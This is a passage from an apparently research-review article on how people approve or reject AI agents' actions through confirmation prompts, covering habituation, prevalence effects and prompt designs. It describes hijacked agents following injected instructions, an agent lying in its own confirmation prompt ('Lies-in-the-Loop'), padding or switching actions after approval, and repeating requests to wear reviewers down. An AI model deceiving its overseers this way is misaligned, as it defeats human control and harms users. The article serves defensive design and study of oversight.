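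Software that approves harmless requests makes malicious ones more common among the prompts people still see. If 10 of 1,000 requests are malicious and the software approves 900 of the harmless ones, the malicious share of prompts rises from 1% to 10%. People won't necessarily catch more of them. In Yan's experiment, people rejected no more of the overreach when a model filtered their prompts. But overreach was already common there, and the effect of prevalence in laboratory studies is strongest when targets are rare.

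### Seeing the same prompt again

Habituation, the decline in attention to a repeated prompt, can happen whether attacks are rare or common. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling with further repetitions. "Polymorphic" warnings, which changed appearance each time, held attention much better.

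A weaker brain response doesn't prove that people make worse decisions, so the same research group also studied behavior. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues first used brain imaging and eye tracking to follow people through a five-day workweek. Attention declined over the week but partly recovered between days. They then ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings when installing apps on their phones. People heeded the warnings less over time, but the decline was much smaller for those whose warnings changed appearance.

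Changing the look of a confirmation prompt might slow habituation in the same way. But users can't tell from a new color which request is malicious, and nearly all the prompts it draws attention to will be harmless. People may also get used to the changes over months. The recovery between days suggests that timing matters too, and that fifty prompts in one afternoon could be worse than ten a day for a week.

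Habits can apparently carry over from one kind of dialog to another. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Users accepted the dialog more blindly the more it resembled an end-user license agreement, the text people have to accept before using most software. Polite wording and button labels that stressed a free choice made people less likely to consent. If years of license agreements have trained people to click "accept", even the first prompt from a new agent may get little attention. However, Böhme and Köpsell inferred the training from how people reacted to the different versions, and other differences between them could have contributed.

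High approval rates may also have a simpler explanation, since experiments with cookie banners suggest that people often pick whichever answer takes the least effort. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz and colleagues, 2019) tested notices on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. More people accepted tracking when they had two options than when they had to allow cookies for each purpose separately. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the banner didn't steer them, and that putting an option behind extra clicks strongly shifted choices towards the easier ones. Many people may not mind cookies, so these acceptance rates aren't miss rates. But denying an agent's request often takes effort too, because the user has to explain what to do instead.

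### Why do the agent studies disagree?

People rejected most of the bad actions in the browser game and in Yan's experiment, but few of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, where nobody had told them to look for any. We would expect both rarity and repetition to produce a gap in this direction, but the studies also differed in many other ways.

| | Browser game | Yan's simulated day | Anthropic's testers |
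|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | About 34% | 39% | One per session |
| Main job | Spotting threats | Judging an assistant's actions | Coding |
| What people read | Shell commands | Plain English | Shell commands |
| What they could lose | Points | Nothing of their own | Nothing of their own |
| Bad requests rejected | About 66% | 59.6% | 13.6% |

Frequent attacks alone don't make people vigilant. In the experiment with attacked agents, every task contained an attack, but people who got only a notice at the start rarely saw that anything was wrong. This suggests that people become more vigilant under frequent attacks only if they notice some of them or hear about them.

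Rarity could, in principle, account for the whole gap between 59.6% and 13.6% by changing response bias, without any loss of skill. Suppose Yan's participants kept the same skill and the same view of how bad each kind of error is, but only one request in 50 was bad. At the optimal threshold, they would then reject only about 5% of bad requests. If they moved their threshold 70% of the way there, they would reject 13.6%.

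Inattention could produce it just as well. If the same people read only 23% of the prompts and approved the rest unread, they would also reject 13.6% of the bad ones. The false-alarm rate would tell the two explanations apart:

| | Yan's participants | Higher threshold | Reads 23% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad requests rejected | 59.6% | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| Legitimate requests rejected | 5.9% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
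| d′ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

We can't choose between the columns without a false-alarm rate for Anthropic's testers. The drop in their detection rate over a session doesn't let us choose either, because a tester who has approved 50 harmless commands has had time to get used to the prompt and has also learned that dangerous commands are rare.

To isolate the effect of prevalence, an experiment would have to give everyone the same coding task, confirmation prompt and instructions. Each participant could first see 60 requests, either none or a third of them dangerous, and then the same six test requests, one of them dangerous. The researchers would count only the answers to those six, so that both groups are scored on the same dangerous command. To measure the effect of repetition, they could show other participants only 12 requests before the test, again with either none or a third dangerous.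 They could also tell half of the participants the true share of dangerous requests, as Canfield and colleagues varied whether people knew how much of the email was phishing.

If 13.6% of one group and 25% of another rejected the dangerous test command, the researchers would need about 190 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person also judged five harmless test requests, each group would make 950 of those judgments, roughly enough to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 0.2% from one of 1.3%.

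### What if the agent asks again?

When a hijacked agent repeats a rejected request, even a fairly good reviewer is likely to approve it eventually. A reviewer who detects 60% of hijacked requests has a 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, chance of approving at least one of three independent requests. The table gives the same calculation for other detection rates.

| Detection rate | One request | Three requests | Ten requests |
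|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 86% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
| 60% | 40% | 78% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

Real decisions are unlikely to be independent. If 60% of people recognize a certain trick every time and the other 40% never do, the chance of at least one approval stays at 40%, however often the agent asks. But repetition can wear people down, and an attacker may learn from each refusal how to write a better request. If the chance of rejection fell from 60% to 45% and then to 30%, the chance of at least one approval in three attempts would be 92%.

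Software can limit attempts by automatically denying all further requests once an agent has asked a set number of times during a task. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) simulated such a cap in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*. Their simulated reviewer catches 90% of bad requests when fresh. In their main setup, fatigue from legitimate requests lowers this to about 74%, and repeated attempts lower it to about 38% by the tenth. They assumed these figures rather than measuring them in people.

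When the simulated attacker fully controlled the agent and human approval was the main defense, severe actions went through in every run if requests were not capped. A cap of one request reduced this to 17.3% of runs, a cap of two to 37.4%, and a cap of four to 73.2%. Without a cap, even a reviewer who never tired let severe actions through in 92.6% of runs, about the rate expected from 25 independent attempts that each have a 90% chance of being detected.

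Some legitimate tasks need more than one approval, so the cap can prevent the agent from finishing them. With a cap of one, the agent completed 95.4% of its tasks when nobody was attacking it, compared with 99.5% without a cap. A cap also can't make up for a reviewer who misses most attacks, as Anthropic's testers did, because the first malicious request will usually succeed.

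## Which prompt designs help people reject the right requests?

A better prompt might help people reject a malicious request the first time they see it, and there is plenty of room for improvement. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or that had a flaw which could let them. User review contributed to 105 of these. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the user's files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. (A few reports involved both.)

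In one report, a user asked Codex to replace a word in a file. The confirmation prompt showed a long line of shell code that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word and then searched for both words. It also included an option to run `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place, without asking again. Someone fluent in shell code could work out what the long line did, but no one can tell what a short command like `python3 setup.py` will do without seeing the script it runs.

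We can't use these counts to estimate how often poor prompts cause harm, because people mostly post about agents that have gone wrong. But the counts suggest a limit on what better prompts can achieve, since the 80 users who had turned on automatic approval would never have seen them. Zhong and colleagues argue, plausibly, that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to turn on automatic approval, but the reports can't establish this.

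### Showing what led to the request

The best test of a more informative prompt is a November 2026 experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues. Their paper, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studies actions that look harmless unless you know what the agent did earlier. For example, a user asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is unremarkable, so the user can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

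The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompt designs:

1. The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action.
2. The detailed prompt added the exact particulars, such as the recipient and the file.
3. The log added the user's original instructions and a chronological list of everything the agent had done.
4. The "Cumulative Consent Ledger" contained the same facts as the log in a new layout. It quoted the user's restriction at the top, highlighted the relevant steps, and put their combined effect in a statement just above the buttons. In the example, the statement explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't say whether this broke the user's rule.

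After two practice rounds, each person judged 12 requests, six of them malicious. The requests involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of a 12-step task. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the pooled decisions for each design, 120 on malicious requests and 120 on legitimate ones.

| Design | Malicious requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ | c | Median time |
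|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Detailed | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33.2 s |

With more information, people got better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones, but they also became more willing to refuse requests of both kinds. The ledger group rejected 76% of malicious requests, compared with 45% for the group with the conventional prompt. We roughly estimate that the conventional group would have rejected about 57% if they had refused as many legitimate requests as the ledger group did, without getting any better at telling the two kinds apart. Greater willingness to refuse therefore explains about 12 of the 31 percentage points between the groups, and being better at telling the requests apart explains the rest.

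The difference between the conventional prompt and the ledger is probably real, since it is about twice its standard error even if we count each person's six answers to malicious requests as one. The benefit of the ledger over the log is much less certain. After adjustment, the ledger group approved 7.9 percentage points fewer malicious requests, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. About three quarters of the total improvement came from the added facts rather than the new layout. The layout did seem to save about five seconds per decision, though people found both the log and the ledger much more demanding than the conventional prompt.

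The ledger also showed no benefit when the violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the ledger. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed for these cases.

Some of the gain from added information may be specific to the experiment. Participants were judging somebody else's task, and the first two designs didn't show them the user's restriction. A real user wrote the restriction and may well remember it. Half of the requests in the experiment were also malicious, whereas nearly every request at work is legitimate, so refusing 14% of them would be a serious nuisance.

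A ledger could show the bookkeeper that the idea of emailing the vendor list, or the accountant's address, came from an invoice. But the statements in the experiment were always correct, and real software has to work them out. In a separate test without participants, the researchers' monitoring software flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and gave no verdict on six. When the researchers hid part of the record of the agent's actions, the software's detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 64%. A user who sees a reassuring statement after such a miss might be worse off than one who sees no statement. Nobody has tested that yet, and Hossain and colleagues call it a necessary next study.

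### Who writes the prompt?

In many products, the agent writes the description that the user reads, so a hijacked agent may be able to lie in the confirmation prompt. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) discusses an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which the agent describes a harmless action but a different command runs if the user approves. The agent can also pad the prompt with harmless text until the dangerous part scrolls out of view, or switch the action after the user has approved it.

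Two safeguards address these tricks. With a trusted display, software outside the agent's control writes the prompt from the actual action. With effect binding, an approval is valid only for the exact action shown. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a system that combines them:

1. The agent sends the proposed action to a separate program, the gateway, which puts it into a standard form and stores it.
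2. The gateway creates the prompt from this stored action and shows it on the user's phone. The agent's own explanation appears in a box labeled as untrusted.
3. If the user approves, the phone signs a digital fingerprint of the action, which would change if any detail changed.
4. The gateway carries out the stored action once. If the agent comes back with different details, the gateway refuses.

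The Bybit theft shows why users need both an approval that is valid only for one exact transaction and a trusted display they can read. The signers' approval was limited in this way, but they had no such display.

Many developers don't get effect binding from the tools they use. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages for building agents and could measure binding for eight approval mechanisms. Three kept the approved action fixed, one did so only partly, and four let it change after approval.

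An evaluation published in October 2026 used 15 language models and simple simulations of a user as approvers, with no human participants. The models judged 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. They caught 30% of the attacks when given only the agent's description and 98% when given the trusted prompt. In one attack, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a hidden copy to an outside address. All 15 models approved the email based on the agent's description, which left out the copy, but refused it when the trusted prompt listed both recipients.

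People can't catch an attack that the description leaves out either, so they would surely benefit from a truthful prompt too. How much is unknown, because a model reads every line and a busy person may not. With the trusted prompt, the models also refused 16% of the harmless requests, up from none. Most of these refusals occurred because the test replaced the text of each message with a placeholder, which the models objected to. Without those refusals, the figure would be about 2%.

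It's unclear whether the prompt should include the agent's explanation. Researchers programmed one simulated user to believe the explanation whenever it was visible. Attacks on this user succeeded 54% of the time with the trusted prompt, no less often than with the agent's description alone, but only 5% of the time once the researchers removed the explanation. This doesn't show how people would respond, and the language models mostly ignored the explanation. But the explanation is the easiest part of the prompt to read, and people who accepted wrong answers from a web agent often did so because its process sounded reasonable. Until somebody tests this with users, leaving the explanation out seems safer.

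### What browser warnings achieved

Web browsers have interrupted people with security warnings for much longer than agents have. Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008), in *You've Been Warned*, had 60 people buy cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards and then check their email. Among the real order confirmations was a phishing email about an order. Almost everyone clicked on its link, and what they saw next depended on their browser:

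| Warning | People who entered their details on a fake site |
|---|---|
| None | 9 of 10 |
| Passive warning in Internet Explorer | 9 of 10 |
| Active warning in Internet Explorer | 9 of 20 |
| Active warning in Firefox | 0 of 20 |

The active warnings blocked the page until the person chose what to do. The passive one was a small box that could take five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing dismissed it by accident. Six of the ten people in that group missed it at least once for this reason. In the experiment with attacked agents, the alert that interrupted people also did better than a notice at the start.

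The difference between the two active warnings is more useful for designing prompts, because a confirmation prompt already interrupts the user. Half of the people who saw Internet Explorer's active warning thought they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of those who saw Firefox's. Internet Explorer's warning resembled the browser's warnings about faulty website certificates, which many people had learned to ignore. One participant said, "Oh, I always ignore those." People had chosen their own browsers, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the comments support Egelman and colleagues' advice that serious warnings shouldn't look like minor ones. By the same reasoning, a request to send a file outside the firm shouldn't look like the fifty requests to edit files that came before it.

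Two people never read the warning. They closed the window and clicked the link again four or five times before deciding that the site was broken. They were safe because closing the window, the easiest response, was also a safe one. A confirmation prompt can work the same way if closing the dialog counts as a refusal.

Results from everyday use are also fairly encouraging. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. The table shows how often they continued to the site despite the warning.

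| Reason for the warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Failed security certificate check | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded between 77% and 93% of browser warnings about malicious software and phishing. Anthropic's testers, by comparison, blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. The browsers showed the malware and phishing warnings only for sites on a list of known threats, and the list was almost always right. Certificate warnings often come from a harmless mistake by the website's owner, and people ignored them much more often. An ordinary confirmation prompt is an even weaker signal, because it appears for every action of a certain kind and nearly all of those actions are harmless. An agent's software can produce warnings as reliable as the browsers' malware and phishing warnings only if it can detect attacks reliably.

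Requiring extra clicks doesn't seem to help much. Chrome required two clicks to get past a warning about malicious software or phishing, while Firefox required one, yet Chrome's users continued more often. Firefox's certificate warning required three clicks, and 84% of the people who made the first two also made the third. People would probably click through an extra "Are you sure?" after each approval too.

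### Making people read the important detail

A prompt can interrupt people without getting them to read its most important line. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested ways to draw attention to that line. In the first experiment, 2,277 people who thought they were reviewing online games were asked to install software. The prompt listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. Several designs kept the install button disabled until people had waited for an animation to finish, moved the mouse across the publisher's name, or typed the name. Most of these designs reliably reduced installations from the fake publisher relative to installations from the real one. Simply printing the name in yellow on black also worked surprisingly well.

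The yellow text was much less effective after people had seen it many times. In another experiment, 872 people had to dismiss the same dialog repeatedly for five minutes. One line showed how many they had dismissed, but partway through it changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. At most 20% of people who saw the plain or yellow versions followed the instruction the first time it appeared, compared with 44% to 74% for the designs that disabled the button. The design that required typing worked best.

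This is the strongest evidence that a prompt's design can overcome habituation. Unlike a change in appearance alone, these designs lead people to the detail that matters. However, the experiment didn't involve security, and people who found the slower dialogs annoying had more reason to try to avoid them. The delays also add up. Moving the mouse across the text took 37 seconds the first time and still added three or four seconds after practice.

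A confirmation prompt might work better if it asked a bookkeeper to look up the recipient's address and enter it before seeing the agent's version, so that the software could compare the two. Asking her to type an address that is already on screen wouldn't help if she doesn't know the right one, because she could copy the attacker's.

*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes a pilot study that tests a more general version of this idea in high school computer science classes. Some students only confirm an agent's actions, while others first have to predict what the agent will do. A third approach uses questions written by the agent, to see whether a compromised agent can exploit them. The planted problems include misleading summaries and hidden changes to an action's details. Sabri counts both the problems students catch and the clean requests they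 flag, which are needed to calculate sensitivity. The published abstract gives no results, and the poster isn't online.

Asking people to predict the agent's next action could work because they have to recall what they wanted before they read the agent's fluent version of it. People in Yan's experiment also decided in advance, by writing standing rules, and they ended up blocking less. But those rules covered whole categories of action, not just the next one. People wouldn't tolerate predicting every file edit, so this design is practical only if the agent seldom asks for confirmation.

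### Asking less often

Most of these designs demand more effort for each prompt, which users will accept only if there are few prompts. But software that prompts users about everything it can't interpret can interrupt them often. Weng built a prototype that prompts the user if it detects something dangerous in a command or can't determine what the command does. It let through 10.0% of 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary programs without a prompt. But it would also have interrupted the user for 87.0% of 28,798 normal commands because it couldn't inspect them. The share in daily work could be quite different, because the test counted rare commands as much as common ones. Adding programs to the prototype's list of trusted tools would reduce the number of prompts but let more misuse through.

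Software can avoid some of this tradeoff by making actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts them. If an agent builds a program that contains malicious code, an ordinary prompt would show only the build command, `cargo build`. YoloFS lets the command run and then lists the files it changed, such as the one that controls who can log in to the computer. It interrupts the agent only for sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo a leak.

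On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded as often as usual and needed less input from the user. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the damage stayed on the list of changes for the user to judge. The researchers didn't test whether users would spot it, and many people might miss it in a long list. This approach also can't take back an email or payment that has already been sent.

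For payments, software can restrict an agent before the agent reads anything an attacker might have written. *Trident* (2026) describes a system for requests such as "take care of what the caterer's email asks for". A language model that sees only trusted information first sets limits for the task, such as one payment of at most $5,000 to a vendor on file. The account number comes from the firm's vendor records, so a line in the email about new bank details can't redirect the money. If the agent needs to exceed the task's limits, fixed rules determine whether the software asks the user. If it does, the prompt shows the exact action and labels any text from outside. The agent can't exceed the limits set by the firm's administrator even if the user approves, so a careless approval can do less harm.

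A rough calculation shows how filtering changes the user's job. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, ten of them malicious. The software flags actions as often as Hossain and colleagues' monitor did in its test, and the user is as accurate and as fast as the people in their experiment. In the last two rows, the user sees the ledger.

| Who decides | Prompts | Attacks stopped | Legitimate actions refused | User's time |
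|---|---|---|---|---|
| User judges everything with the conventional prompt | 1,000 | 4.5 | 83 | 4.5 hours |
| User judges everything with the ledger | 1,000 | 7.6 | 140 | 9.2 hours |
| User judges what the software flags or can't decide | 67 | 7.1 | 8 | 37 minutes |
| Software blocks what it flags, user judges what it can't decide | 17 | 9.3 | 44 | 9 minutes |

Asking the user about every action is the worst policy here, even with the best prompt, because it takes more than a working day and stops more legitimate work than either kind of filtering. The last two rows show that letting the user overrule the software allows about 35 more legitimate actions but also about two more attacks. That may be a good trade for file edits but a bad one for payments.

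The real numbers would differ from those in the table. The first two rows are too optimistic because nobody would judge the thousandth prompt as carefully as the twelfth. The monitor's results come from scripted attacks, and its detection of violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86% to 75% when the researchers adapted the attacks to it. When the software can't decide, usually because part of the record is missing, the ledger would show less and the user would probably do worse than assumed in the table.
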